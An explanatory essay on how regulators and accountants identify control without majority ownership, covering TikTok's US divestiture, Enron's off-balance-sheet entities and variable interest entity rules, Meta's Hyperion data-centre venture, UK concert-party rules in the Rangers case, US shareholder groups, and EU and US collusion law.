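TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, spent years trying to reach a mitigation agreement with CFIUS. Its 2022 proposal would have stored American users' data with the US software company Oracle, which would also have inspected TikTok's code. The government rejected the plan, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance. In 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which effectively required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or see it banned.

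A sale under the Act must meet two conditions, and the president decides whether it does. First, the app must no longer be under a foreign adversary's control. A company fails this condition if persons from an adversary country own at least 20 percent of it, or if it is subject to their direction or control. Second, the sale must rule out any "operational relationship" with the former owner's adversary-controlled businesses, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which videos each user sees.

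The new owner, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over in January 2026. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX each have 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, and other investors own the rest. MGX's stake does not count towards the 20 percent threshold because the United Arab Emirates is not an adversary country under the Act.

President Trump had approved the plan in a September 2025 executive order. He found that it was a qualifying divestiture because Americans would own most of the venture, ByteDance would own less than 20 percent, and the venture would control the algorithm while outside security partners monitored its retraining. The venture says it retrains the algorithm on American users' data, keeps the algorithm in Oracle's cloud, and has a majority-American board.

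Others doubt that ByteDance has given up control. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, warned in September 2025 that a licensing deal could leave the new company dependent on ByteDance's algorithm and open to Chinese influence. A Chinese official had said that month that the two governments' framework included licensing the algorithm. ByteDance's side of the business also kept the US advertising, online shopping and marketing operations.

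ByteDance gave up its majority and no longer appoints most of the directors, so the change in ownership is real. But its 19.9 percent stake is a poor measure of its remaining influence. The stake is almost twice the level at which the FCC would presume control if the venture held an FCC licence. Under the CFIUS definition, the venture's contracts would matter more than either percentage.

Those contracts also make the second condition hard to meet. A business that sells a video app's advertising has an operational relationship with the app in any ordinary sense of the phrase. Retraining lets the venture change what the algorithm recommends, but the venture may still need ByteDance's permission to alter the underlying software, or its help to keep that software working with TikTok abroad.

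The Virgin America case suggests how to examine the licence. The Department of Transportation asked whether the airline could operate without the Virgin name and without owing anything for dropping it. For TikTok, a reviewer would need to know whether the venture can replace ByteDance's algorithm without a penalty, and whether ByteDance can end the licence if it dislikes what the venture does. The public descriptions of the deal do not answer either question.

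## Finding control without shares: special purpose entities after Enron

Accountants also have to decide who controls a business when control comes from contracts. A company that controls another entity must usually consolidate it, which means adding all of the entity's assets and debts to its own accounts. If a manufacturer owes $500 million and controls an entity that owes $300 million, its consolidated accounts show $800 million of debt. If it does not control the entity, its accounts show only its own $500 million of debt and the value of its investment in the entity, so it looks like a much safer borrower to lenders.

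The traditional test of control is a majority of the votes. This works for an ordinary company, whose shareholders have a lot of money at stake and elect a board that can change its plans. A special purpose entity (SPE) does one narrow job, such as owning a building or a pool of loans. Its founding documents may settle most decisions in advance, contracts may assign the rest, and nearly all of its money may come from lenders. The holders of its few shares then have almost nothing to vote on. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, reasoned that voting rights are not an effective way to identify who controls an entity if its equity is too small to finance its activities without further support (quoted in a comment letter published by IAS Plus, 2008).

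### Enron and the 3 percent convention

In the 1990s a company could leave an SPE out of its accounts only if an independent owner controlled the SPE, invested at least 3 percent of its capital and kept that money at risk (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002, *Report of Investigation*). Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regarded 3 percent as a minimum and thought some SPEs needed more.

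Powers and colleagues were directors of Enron, the Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. Their report traces much of the trouble to a partnership called JEDI. Enron and CalPERS, a California public pension fund, each put $250 million into it in 1993. Because Enron and CalPERS controlled JEDI jointly, Enron did not consolidate it. In 1997 Enron agreed to buy CalPERS out for $383 million, and it needed a new independent partner to keep JEDI's debts off its accounts. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, proposed an entity called Chewco, with himself as manager. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose his role, so Michael Kopper, a less senior employee who reported to him, became manager instead.

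Enron and Kopper could not find outside investors. By the end of the year Chewco had a $240 million loan from Barclays, which Enron guaranteed, a $132 million advance from JEDI itself, and $11.5 million described as equity. The equity was almost exactly 3 percent of the total. About $125,000 of it came from Kopper, who was hardly independent of Enron. The rest came from Barclays, under documents that let the bank treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI supplied. That left at most $4.9 million of the equity at risk, or 1.3 percent of Chewco's capital.

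The control condition was harder to judge than the missing equity, which could be calculated once someone found the documents. Kopper managed Chewco's general partner, but he had transferred his interest in its limited partner to William Dodson, whom Enron's finance staff later knew to be his domestic partner. Powers and colleagues thought the new structure might have been enough to show that Kopper did not control Chewco. Even if he did, he was too junior for his control to count clearly as Enron's.

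Enron found them in late October 2001. It and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, agreed that Enron should have consolidated both Chewco and JEDI from November 1997. The correction had these effects:

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $153 million | $685 million |
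| 2000 | $979 million | $91 million | $628 million |

Andersen dismissed the three directors' report as "nothing more than a self-review", according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). One of the directors had sat on the board during the transactions, and Fastow and Kopper refused to answer most of the directors' questions. These are reasons for caution about how the report divides the blame, but they matter less for the equity shortfall, which Andersen had accepted, though it said it had not known about the cash security in 1997.

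Even a genuine 3 percent from outsiders would have left most of the risk with Enron. Another group of entities, the Raptors, promised to cover losses on Enron's investments. A partnership managed by Fastow supplied their outside equity, but Enron provided most of their capital, mainly in its own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. The Raptors accounted for $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. When Enron's shares and its investments lost value at the same time, two of the Raptors could no longer pay what they owed.

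### Counting expected losses

FASB responded in January 2003 with Interpretation No. 46 (FIN 46). According to CFO magazine, the new test depended mainly on who stood to gain or lose most from an entity with unclear ownership. FIN 46 introduced the term "variable interest entity" (VIE) for an entity that the voting test does not suit, and "primary beneficiary" for the company that has to consolidate it. The primary beneficiary was the company that absorbed most of the VIE's expected losses or received most of its expected gains. If one company absorbed most of the losses and another received most of the gains, the one that absorbed the losses had to consolidate, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

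"Expected losses" here has a technical meaning. It measures how far an entity's results might fall below their average, so even a profitable entity has expected losses:

EL = Σ pₖ × (m − vₖ), summing over every outcome k that is worse than average,

where m is the average value of the entity's assets, vₖ is their value in outcome k, and pₖ is the probability of that outcome.

Suppose a retailer moves customer loans with a total expected value of $100 million into an SPE. An outside investor buys all of the SPE's shares for $3 million, and a bank lends the other $97 million because the retailer guarantees the debt. The loans have a 10 percent chance of falling $4 million short of their expected value and a 1 percent chance of falling $30 million short. Otherwise they do slightly better than expected. Expected losses are $400,000 plus $300,000, or $700,000.

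The investor loses the first $3 million in both bad outcomes, so his share of the expected losses is 11 percent of $3 million, or $330,000. The retailer bears the remaining $370,000, or 53 percent, and therefore has to consolidate the SPE.

Now the investor also buys a $1 million note that absorbs the next losses after the shares, and the bank lends $1 million less. His part rises to 11 percent of $4 million, or $440,000, and the retailer's drops to $260,000, or 37 percent of the total. The retailer no longer consolidates the SPE, although it would still lose $26 million in the worst case.

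Banks used notes like this for their asset-backed commercial paper conduits. A conduit sells short-term debt to buy loans or unpaid invoices, usually with a promise of support from its sponsoring bank. Asset Securitization Report's *Two to four conduits could make deadline* reports that, before a June 30 deadline under FIN 46, rating agencies noticed a flurry of restructuring, mostly variations on the expected-loss note. Mondaq (2009) reports that many sponsors were still avoiding consolidation this way six years later.

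Bens and Monahan studied how sponsors of asset-backed commercial paper reacted to FIN 46 and its Canadian counterpart in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes* (2008). They found that the volume of this paper began to fall when FIN 46 appeared, mainly because American and Canadian banks sponsored less of it. Banks also paid for restructurings to avoid consolidation. A general loss of interest in commercial paper is a less likely explanation for the fall, because it was concentrated among the banks that the new rules affected.

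The restructured conduits did not protect the banks for long. The economist Viral Acharya and his co-authors found that when investors stopped buying conduit debt in the financial crisis, the sponsoring banks bore the losses, not outside investors. They concluded that banks had set up conduits mainly to lower their capital requirements, so accounting was only part of the motive.

FIN 46 could also be over-inclusive. According to Asset Securitization Report, the original version counted management fees as part of an entity's returns, so the manager of a pool of debts might have had to consolidate the pool while owning little or none of its equity.

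### The power test

In June 2009 FASB issued Statement 167 (FAS 167), which stopped using the calculation to choose the primary beneficiary and asked who has power over the entity. The present test has four steps:

1. **Find the company's interest.** It must have a variable interest, which Deloitte's *4.3 Identifying a Variable Interest* defines as a contractual, ownership or other financial interest that changes with the value of the entity's net assets. Shares and guarantees are common examples.
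2. **Check whether the entity is a VIE.** Under FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009), it is one if its equity at risk cannot finance its activities without further subordinated support. It is also one if its equity holders, as a group, lack the power to direct its most important activities, the obligation to absorb its expected losses or the right to its remaining profits. For an entity that is not a VIE, the accountant goes back to counting votes.
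3. **Look for power.** Identify the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance, and then who directs them.
4. **Look for a significant stake in the results.** The same company must have to absorb losses, or have a right to benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

A company must consolidate the VIE only if it meets both of the last two conditions. It doesn't need to own shares. FASB (2015) points out that a lender or a guarantor can be the primary beneficiary. Deloitte's *Appendix C — Expected Losses and Expected Residual Returns* explains that an accountant may still need to compare equity with expected losses at the second step.

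The retailer's SPE is a VIE because the bank would not lend to it without the guarantee. Suppose the founding documents fix which loans the SPE buys, while the retailer decides how to treat customers who stop paying. Those decisions probably affect the SPE's results more than any others, so the retailer has power. The retailer could also lose $26 million, which is large for an entity of this size, so it must consolidate the SPE whether or not the investor buys the extra note.

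The retailer can also escape this test by giving the decisions about late payers to an unrelated firm that it cannot easily dismiss. The table assumes that each change leaves the earlier ones in place and that an accountant following the old convention would have accepted the investor's votes as control.

| Arrangement | 3 percent convention | FIN 46 | Present test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor holds the shares; retailer guarantees the debt | Not consolidated | Consolidated | Consolidated |
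| Investor also buys the $1 million note | Not consolidated | Not consolidated | Consolidated |
| Unrelated firm takes over decisions about late payers | Not consolidated | Not consolidated | Not consolidated |

The last row follows from the purpose of consolidation, which is to combine a company's accounts with those of the entities it controls. The company can disclose other risks in the notes to its accounts. It also gives up more by ceding real decisions than by selling a small note. But someone who reads only the balance sheet will still miss the $26 million.

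Each company applies the test separately. Only one should have power over a given VIE, but Mondaq points out that inconsistent judgments could in theory lead two companies to consolidate the same VIE. Such judgments could also leave the VIE out of every company's accounts, if each company considers the other's decisions more important.

International Financial Reporting Standard 10 (IFRS 10), which listed groups in Europe and many other countries follow, has no separate category for VIEs. An investor controls an entity if it has power over the activities that significantly affect the entity's returns, is exposed or has rights to variable returns from the entity, and can use its power to affect those returns. The retailer would probably get the same answers under IFRS 10 as under the current American test.

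International and American accounting rules differ more in how they treat ordinary companies. In one IFRS 10 example, an investor has 48 percent of the votes, thousands of others have no more than 1 percent each, and none of them have agreed to act together. The investor has power because the other votes are so dispersed. An American company would normally need a majority of the votes, or a contract giving it control, to consolidate such a business.

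### Meta's Hyperion data centre

The largest recent dispute over the American test concerns Hyperion, an AI data centre campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture to develop and own the campus. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80 percent of the venture, and Meta would keep 20 percent. Beignet Investor, a holding company for Blue Owl's share, sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*.

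Meta will rent the campus from 2029. The first leases last four years and commit it to about $12.3 billion, with options to stay for up to 20 years. If Meta leaves early, it may have to pay under a guarantee of the campus's value. The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If the guaranteed value were $20 billion when Meta left and the campus was worth only $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that this guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

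Meta treats the venture as a VIE but does not consolidate it. It put its maximum exposure to loss at $45.99 billion in March 2026, including its investment, the leases, further funding and the full guarantee. A loss near that figure would be significant to a venture with development costs of about $27 billion, so whether Meta must consolidate depends on whether it has power over the venture's most important decisions. Meta says those decisions are about finding later tenants for the campus or selling it, and that it does not have the power to make them.

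There is a reasonable case for this. The rent from the first leases covers less than half of the development cost, so most of the venture's return depends on what happens after those leases end. But what happens then depends first on whether Meta renews. The decisions Meta does not control become urgent only if it leaves, and it has already agreed to cover much of the shortfall if they turn out badly. Meta could reply that a tenant's right to renew is not a power to run the building.

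Meta also manages the construction and the property. Delays or extra costs could hurt the venture long before it needs another tenant. Villpress, a news website, reports that some investors and lawmakers see Meta's expertise in data centres as a form of control. Expertise alone does not meet the power test, since a hired builder may know more than its client and still have to follow instructions. If Meta could settle the design and budget without Blue Owl's consent, that would be stronger evidence.

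Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the treatment but listed it as a "critical audit matter", a label for especially difficult judgments. The difficulty was again in deciding which activities matter most and whether Meta directs them. The Wall Street Journal called the listing a red flag. McKenna, in *Beyond the hype*, considers the warning useful but argues that such a label is not evidence of aggressive accounting. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) acknowledges that EY's opinion on the accounts was unqualified, but its columnist thinks that keeping the debt off Meta's accounts fits badly with the risk the bond investors believed they were taking.

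That objection is serious, but it concerns who bears the losses. The size of Meta's guarantee might have decided the case under FIN 46, but under the present test it cannot do so unless Meta also has power over the entity.

Hyperion is also a poor parallel to Chewco. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, according to Verdict, and Meta has disclosed its guarantee and maximum exposure. Chewco had almost no outside money, and even many Enron employees who dealt with it did not know who owned it.

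McKenna reports that SEC staff said in December 2025 that AI data centres raise difficult questions about consolidation. On July 30, 2026, securities lawyer William Edick asked the SEC for its correspondence about Meta's accounting and about a Google venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta* reports that both requests were pending and that neither alleges wrongdoing.

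Meta has announced a similar venture with the investment firm BlackRock for a data centre in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock will own 80 percent, with $12.5 billion of debt financing. Meta will rent the whole campus on four-year leases and again guarantee its value.

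## Treating several shareholders as one in takeovers

Several shareholders can control a company together without owning any part of one another. They may also have no written contract, which is where an accountant can usually start when looking for the company that controls a special purpose entity. Takeover law has to deal with such groups because it places an expensive duty on whoever gains control.

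In Britain this duty comes from Rule 9 of the Takeover Code, which the Takeover Panel administers. Anyone who reaches 30 percent of a company's votes must offer to buy all the other shares, so that every shareholder can sell when control changes hands. The threshold is below a majority because 30 percent is often enough to win a shareholder vote. Without a rule on acting in concert, two allies could avoid the duty by buying 29 percent each.

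### Who counts as acting in concert

The Takeover Panel's *Presumptions of the definition of “acting in concert” and related matters* (2022) sets out the current definition. People act in concert if they cooperate, under a formal or informal agreement or understanding, to gain or consolidate control of a company or to defeat a bid for it. Sagayam (2017) explains in *Learnings from Some Recent Contested Cases Before the UK Takeover Panel* that "nods and winks" can be enough. Direct evidence of the parties' communications is rare, so the Panel may infer an understanding from the circumstances.

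The Panel also presumes that some people act together. They include:

- companies under common control, which here means 30 percent of the votes or a majority of the equity;
- two companies, if one has at least 30 percent of the other's equity, even without votes;
- a company and its directors, with the directors' close relatives and related trusts;
- any person and their close relatives and related trusts;
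- a bidder or target company and its financial advisers.

Like the FCC, the Panel treats votes and equity differently in a chain of companies. If one company has 30 percent of the votes in a second, which has 30 percent of the votes in a third, the Panel presumes that all three act together. If each stake were instead 40 percent of the equity with no votes, the first company's indirect interest in the third would be 16 percent, too little for the Panel to presume that the first and third act together.

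A company can normally rebut the presumption about its pension scheme by showing that an independent manager has absolute discretion over trading, voting and accepting offers. Relatives seldom have documents showing that kind of independence. In 2015 the Panel censured the Jersey investor Bob Morton, who had arranged for his four sons to buy shares in the listed company Armour. Sagayam reports that Morton did not regard them as a concert party, but the Panel found that he should have made an offer after the acquisition of 39.1 percent of the votes.

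Suppose Ada has 20 percent of a listed company and Ben has 9 percent. They agree to take control together, and Ben buys another 2 percent. He has 11 percent on his own, but the Panel adds Ada's 20 percent and counts 31 percent. Ben's purchase took them over the threshold, so he would normally have to offer cash for the other 69 percent, at no less than the highest price either of them had paid in the past year. If that price values the company at £100 million, buying £2 million of shares could cost him another £69 million.

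The result is different if Ada already had 20 percent and Ben 11 percent when they first agreed to cooperate. Sagayam points out that coming together does not trigger an offer by itself, although the next share either of them buys will. They can vote their 31 percent together for years as long as neither buys more. This is a gap in a rule meant to let other shareholders sell when control changes. Closing it would mean imposing a £69 million bill because of a conversation, which would require much more confidence about what the two had said.

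A planned purchase can also go ahead without an offer if the other shareholders agree. According to JD Supra, the waiver procedure requires the company to send its shareholders a circular before the transaction.

### Dave King and Rangers

The longest test of these rules concerned Rangers, the Glasgow football club. According to the Takeover Panel's *Ruling of the Hearings Committee* (2019), the businessman Dave King and other supporters offered the club £16 million in October 2014 if they could choose four directors, with King as chairman. The board refused. Its chairman had warned King that the Panel would probably regard the investors as a concert party.

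In December the investment firm Laxey Partners, which owned just over 16 percent of Rangers, became willing to sell, though not to King. Three other supporters, George Letham, Douglas Park and George Taylor, agreed to buy its shares. On December 27, Letham emailed King the price, named two other institutions whose shares might be available, and suggested buying those shares at the same time. On December 31 he reminded King that his own group would have 19.7 percent after the Laxey purchase. He wrote that if they wanted to stay under 30 percent and avoid having to make an offer, they should buy only the 10 percent that belonged to one of the institutions, Artemis. King bought that stake and more, which took the four men's combined holding to 34.05 percent.

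Letham's reminder made sense only if he expected the Panel to add their holdings together. When a Panel official telephoned in January 2015, King denied having discussed the purchases with Letham in advance. He later said he had deleted his emails and could not recover them, but the Panel got them from his broker, Cantor Fitzgerald. The Hearings Committee, which reviews decisions by the Panel's staff, thought the case might well have been impossible to prove without the emails. Buyers who arranged the same deal by telephone would have had a better chance of avoiding a finding against them.

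King also argued that there was no formal consortium or agreement to vote together. The committee replied that a loose group cooperating for a common purpose was enough. It accepted that he had invested out of love for the club, not for profit, but the Panel's definition does not depend on motive.

New Oasis Asset Limited (NOAL), a British Virgin Islands company, bought the shares rather than King himself. A Gibraltar company owned NOAL as trustee of a Guernsey trust that King had set up for himself and his family. King said that independent trustees ran NOAL and that he had no authority over it. Both the presumption about related trusts and the evidence were against him. Sagayam notes that the broker's paperwork described the purpose as buying Rangers shares "for Mr Dave King". NOAL then called the shareholders' meeting that made him chairman. The Takeover Appeal Board, the final stage of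 appeal within the Panel system, found no evidence that NOAL had used its own judgement in buying the shares or calling the meeting.

King relied on the trust again when the Panel went to court, this time arguing that he could not access the money for an offer. Scottish Legal News' *Judges publish reasons for rejecting Rangers chairman’s appeal against court order* puts the cost of the offer at about £11 million, at 20p a share. Scotland's appeal court found that King had true control over the funds used to buy the shares and probably still controlled NOAL's money. Laird, another company owned by a family trust, announced an offer a month after the court ordered King to bid. The money for the offer came from a dividend paid by a company that King had founded.

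| Date | Step | Full months since the last purchase |
|---|---|---|
| January 2, 2015 | King's side completes its purchases | 0 |
| June 7, 2016 | Panel staff order an offer | 17 |
| December 5, 2016 | The Hearings Committee upholds the order | 23 |
| March 13, 2017 | The Takeover Appeal Board dismisses King's appeal | 26 |
| December 22, 2017 | A Scottish court orders King to bid | 35 |
| February 28, 2018 | The appeal court orders him to bid within 30 days | 37 |
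| April 27, 2018 | The Panel begins contempt proceedings | 39 |
| January 25, 2019 | Laird publishes a valid offer | 48 |

The offer lapsed three weeks later because acceptances and the group's existing shares came to 47.12 percent, short of the 50 percent that the Code requires. The Hearings Committee found no clear evidence that the delay had seriously harmed other shareholders, since the shares had mostly traded above 20p. It still declared King unlikely to comply with the Code, which barred British financial firms from acting for him in takeovers for four years.

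This sanction, called cold-shouldering, works best on people who expect to do more deals. The University of Oxford's *Disciplining Outsiders in UK Takeover Transactions* (2019) points out that King was making a single investment with his own money. He was also unusual in resisting the Panel. Its staff probably make hundreds of rulings a year, Sagayam estimates, and the parties contest very few. The Rangers case is therefore better evidence of how long a determined shareholder can resist than of how long enforcement normally takes.

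### Groups under American law

American federal law does not require a shareholder who gains control to bid for the remaining shares. Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act instead requires anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the stake and any plans for the company. If two or more people act as a group to acquire, hold or dispose of shares, the law treats them as one person.

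In takeover cases too, courts accept informal agreements and circumstantial evidence as proof that investors formed a group, but investors who talk to each other and buy into the same business do not always count as one. In *Hallwood Realty Partners v Gotham Partners* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that several investors in the same property partnership had not formed a group, even though they had been in contact.

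In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule stating that shareholders can form a group without an express agreement. Investors objected that the rule could cover ordinary conversations between shareholders. In October 2023 the SEC dropped that part of the proposal and published guidance instead.

| What shareholders do | Does it make them a group? |
|---|---|
| Exchange views on the company, or meet its managers together, and do nothing more | No |
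| Jointly submit a non-binding shareholder proposal | No |
| Listen to an activist's request for support without committing themselves | No |
| Announce how they will vote and why | No |
| Publish campaign material jointly with an activist | Possibly |
| Buy because a large shareholder told them privately of its coming disclosure, in order to make them buy | Potentially yes |

The last row concerns a practice that companies had complained about for years. A fund that crosses 5 percent knows that its disclosure will probably raise the share price. If it tells friendly funds first, they can buy before the price rises and are likely to support its campaign. The guidance allows the SEC to treat all these funds as a group, even if the friendly funds never promised to vote with the first one.

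### Funds that buy in parallel

Five hedge funds that each held 4.9 percent of a company would together hold 24.5 percent, and none would have to file under section 13(d). Critics call such investors a wolf pack. *The Wolf at the Door* (Coffee and Palia, 2016) describes a loose network of funds that act in parallel but deliberately avoid forming a group. The funds' defenders answer that investors who study the same badly run company will often reach the same conclusion.

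Much of the evidence comes from trading around the day a fund crosses 5 percent. *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors* (Bebchuk, Brav, Jackson and colleagues, 2013) examined about 2,000 disclosures by activist hedge funds. The typical stake was well below 10 percent, and unusually heavy trading occurred mainly on the crossing day and the day after. This pattern is consistent with a fund finishing its own purchases quickly, before other investors notice.

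Wong (2020), in *Wolves at the Door*, used the recent trades listed on the lead fund's disclosure form to separate its purchases from everyone else's. Trading on the crossing day was more than three times its normal level, but the lead fund accounted for only about a quarter of the excess. Wong considered more innocent explanations and concluded that the pattern best fitted lead funds recruiting other investors.

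Wong's breakdown is better evidence than total volume of whether others were buying, because total volume cannot distinguish one large buyer from several smaller ones. The breakdown is weaker evidence of an agreement, since a lead fund may choose to buy on a busy day, when its orders are easier to hide, and traders may notice the buying and follow. *Wolf Pack Activism* (Brav, Dasgupta and Mathews, 2022) uses a theoretical model to show that fund managers competing for investors' money could campaign at the same company in parallel without any agreement. Competition authorities face a similar difficulty when rivals' prices move together.

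*Returns to Hedge Fund Activism* (Becht, Franks, Grant and colleagues, 2017) examines the returns from 1,740 activist campaigns in 23 countries. Nearly a quarter involved more than one activist at the same company, and these earned much higher returns than campaigns by a single fund. Acting together may make activists more effective, but several funds may also choose the companies that are easiest to improve, and neither explanation requires a secret agreement.

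These studies support faster disclosure and the SEC's guidance on advance tips more than they support treating all parallel buyers as a group. Faster disclosure does not require proof of an agreement, and it leaves less time for selective tips. Since February 2024, investors have had five business days to file after crossing 5 percent, down from ten calendar days.

### Leaving room for cooperation

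A broad definition of a group can protect bad managers. A pension fund with 2 percent of a company receives about 2 percent of the benefit from a successful campaign, but bears the whole cost if it acts alone. Sharing that cost with ten other funds makes the campaign worthwhile. If their lawyers say that a joint letter might force them to bid for the company, the funds will probably do nothing.

In 2020 the American company Williams adopted an extreme definition of shareholders acting together. It was part of a "poison pill", a defence that would heavily dilute the shares of anyone whose holding crossed a set threshold, in this case 5 percent. The definition covered shareholders who knowingly acted in parallel, and it could link two who had never spoken if both had acted with the same third person. A Delaware court struck down the pill in 2021, partly because it would discourage ordinary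 communication among shareholders.

How many conversations such rules prevent is hard to measure, but one episode suggests that large investors are cautious. In February 2025 SEC staff warned that an investor who pressures managers, for example by making support for directors depend on a change of policy, might lose the right to file a shorter disclosure form. BlackRock and Vanguard then briefly suspended meetings with companies. The warning concerned investors acting alone, and the penalty was more paperwork, not a duty to bid.

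British and European regulators have tried to reassure shareholders with safe harbours, which list conduct that will not normally count against them. The Takeover Panel's *PCP 10* (2002) quotes a note in the Code that voting together on particular resolutions should not normally lead to an offer. The Panel looks for proposals that seek control of the board. Under its later guidance, replacing two of the chairman, chief executive and finance director is more likely to count as seeking control than adding two non-executives. Shareholders can therefore still campaign effectively. In 2015 Elliott Advisors, which had about 12 percent of the investment company Alliance Trust, won two board seats with support from other institutions and without making a bid.

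The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published its own list in November 2013. Mondaq (2013) attributes it to concern that the perceived risk of acting in concert was inhibiting shareholders in some countries. They may:

- discuss matters that they might raise with the board;
- make representations to the board about the company's policies or actions;
- call a shareholders' meeting, add items to its agenda or propose resolutions, except on board appointments;
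- agree to vote the same way on a particular resolution, such as one on directors' pay, dividends, a share issue or environmental policy, again except on board appointments.

The protection does not cover shareholders who use these activities to gain control. National authorities also decide each case themselves, so a fund operating in several countries may still need advice in each.

ESMA left board appointments out of its safe harbour because they are the most direct route to control and national laws on them differ. Instead, it lists factors for authorities to consider, such as how many directors the shareholders propose, whether they have cooperated before, and whether the appointments would shift the balance of power on the board. These factors are sensible, but they give shareholders who want to replace a failing board less certainty than the safe harbour gives those who object to the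 directors' pay.

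## Inferring coordination without an explicit agreement

Once the Takeover Panel finds an understanding between shareholders, it can add up their votes. Competition authorities have no votes to add up when they examine competing firms, because each firm owns its business and sets its own prices. They still need to know whether the firms chose those prices separately or together, since price fixing can harm customers as much as a monopoly would.

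Firms can reach the same high price without any contact. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each earns $100 a day at the current price. If one cuts its price, it takes the other's customers and earns $180 that day. The other station then matches the cut, and both earn $20 a day from then on. By the end of the second day the station that started the price war has earned $200, no more than if it had done nothing, and afterwards it loses $80 a day. If each owner values tomorrow's profit at a fraction δ of today's, neither gains from cutting the price as long as

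δ ≥ (180 − 100) / (180 − 20) = 0.5.

Economists call this tacit collusion. Both European and American law generally allow it, because each owner has only thought about how the other would react.

### The European test

EU law prohibits anticompetitive agreements and also "concerted practices", which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) defined in *Dyestuffs* (1972). Europe's main dye producers had raised their prices three times in the 1960s, by similar percentages and at nearly the same time. The court said a concerted practice exists where firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Parallel prices did not prove this by themselves, but could be strong evidence of it if normal competition was unlikely to produce them.

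*Suiker Unie* (1975), a case about sugar producers, held that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do or what it expects them to do, but may not have direct or indirect contact with them that influences their conduct or reveals its own plans. Petrol station owners can therefore read each other's price signs, but they cannot telephone each other with tomorrow's prices.

In *Anic* (1999) the court set out what an authority has to establish:

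1. The firms had contact that reduced their uncertainty about one another's future conduct.
2. They then acted on the market.
3. The contact influenced what they did. The court presumes this if a firm took part in the contact and stayed in business, unless the firm proves otherwise.

An authority with notes of a meeting therefore has most of the evidence it needs, but proving concertation from parallel prices alone is much harder, as *Wood Pulp II* (1993) showed. The European Commission had relied heavily on the similar prices that pulp producers announced each quarter. The court's economic experts pointed out that customers wanted early announcements, and that news of them spread quickly through a market with few large sellers. The court held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if there is no other plausible explanation, and it annulled most of the Commission's findings.

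### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires a "contract, combination or conspiracy" and has no separate category for concerted practices. Courts read this phrase as requiring some form of agreement, but they can infer one from circumstances. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking them to make rival cinemas charge at least 25 cents for films that had finished their first run. The letter named all eight as recipients, so each knew that the others had received the same request. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without evidence that they had discussed the letter among themselves, because they knew the plan called for joint action and took part in it.

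The Supreme Court's *Twombly* decision (2007) limited inferences of coordination at the start of a lawsuit. Customers complained that regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons for doing so, and the complaint did not make an agreement plausible.

Claimants who rely on circumstantial evidence must therefore allege "plus factors" beyond parallel conduct. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a federal appeals decision about hotel prices, names three: a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. The court acknowledges that motive and apparently irrational conduct may reveal little when there are few sellers. The two petrol stations, for example,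 have a motive to keep prices high and both decline to undercut, even though they have no agreement.

### Coordinating through a supplier or platform

Competitors can also coordinate through a supplier, customer or platform that deals with all of them. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which the shared company is the hub and the competitors are the spokes. American courts treat it as automatically illegal price-fixing only if there is also an agreement among the competitors, called the rim.

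In the early 1990s Toys R Us, then the largest American toy retailer, was losing business to warehouse clubs such as Costco. It asked manufacturers to stop selling the clubs the same toys it stocked. The manufacturers did not want to give up those sales while their rivals kept them, so Toys R Us passed assurances between them that the others would stop too. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the finding of a conspiracy. A manufacturer acting alone had little reason to give up a growing group of customers, and the assurances explained why several did.

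The hub in the main European case was Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system that travel agencies used on their websites. In August 2009 it asked some agencies what discount the system should apply, according to Steptoe's *Cartel Liability in the Online Space Requires More Than a Sent E-Mail*. De Bandt's *The Court of Justice sheds light on the finding of concerted practices* describes how Eturas then announced through its internal messaging system that it would limit online discounts to between 0 and 3 percent, and changed the software to match. An agency could still give a larger discount, but this took extra technical steps. In 2012 the Lithuanian authority fined 30 agencies more than €1.5 million. Several said they had never received or read the message.

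In *Case C-74/14, Eturas* (2016), the CJEU held that sending agencies the message about the discount cap did not by itself prove that they knew of it, but that a national court could infer knowledge from other evidence. An agency that did know could then be presumed to have joined the concerted practice, even if it never replied. It could avoid liability by, for example, publicly distancing itself from the cap, reporting it to the authorities, or showing that it had systematically given larger discounts. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Inadvertent Collusion in E-Commerce* (2016) explains that a clear objection to the Eturas administrator would have been enough to count as public distancing.

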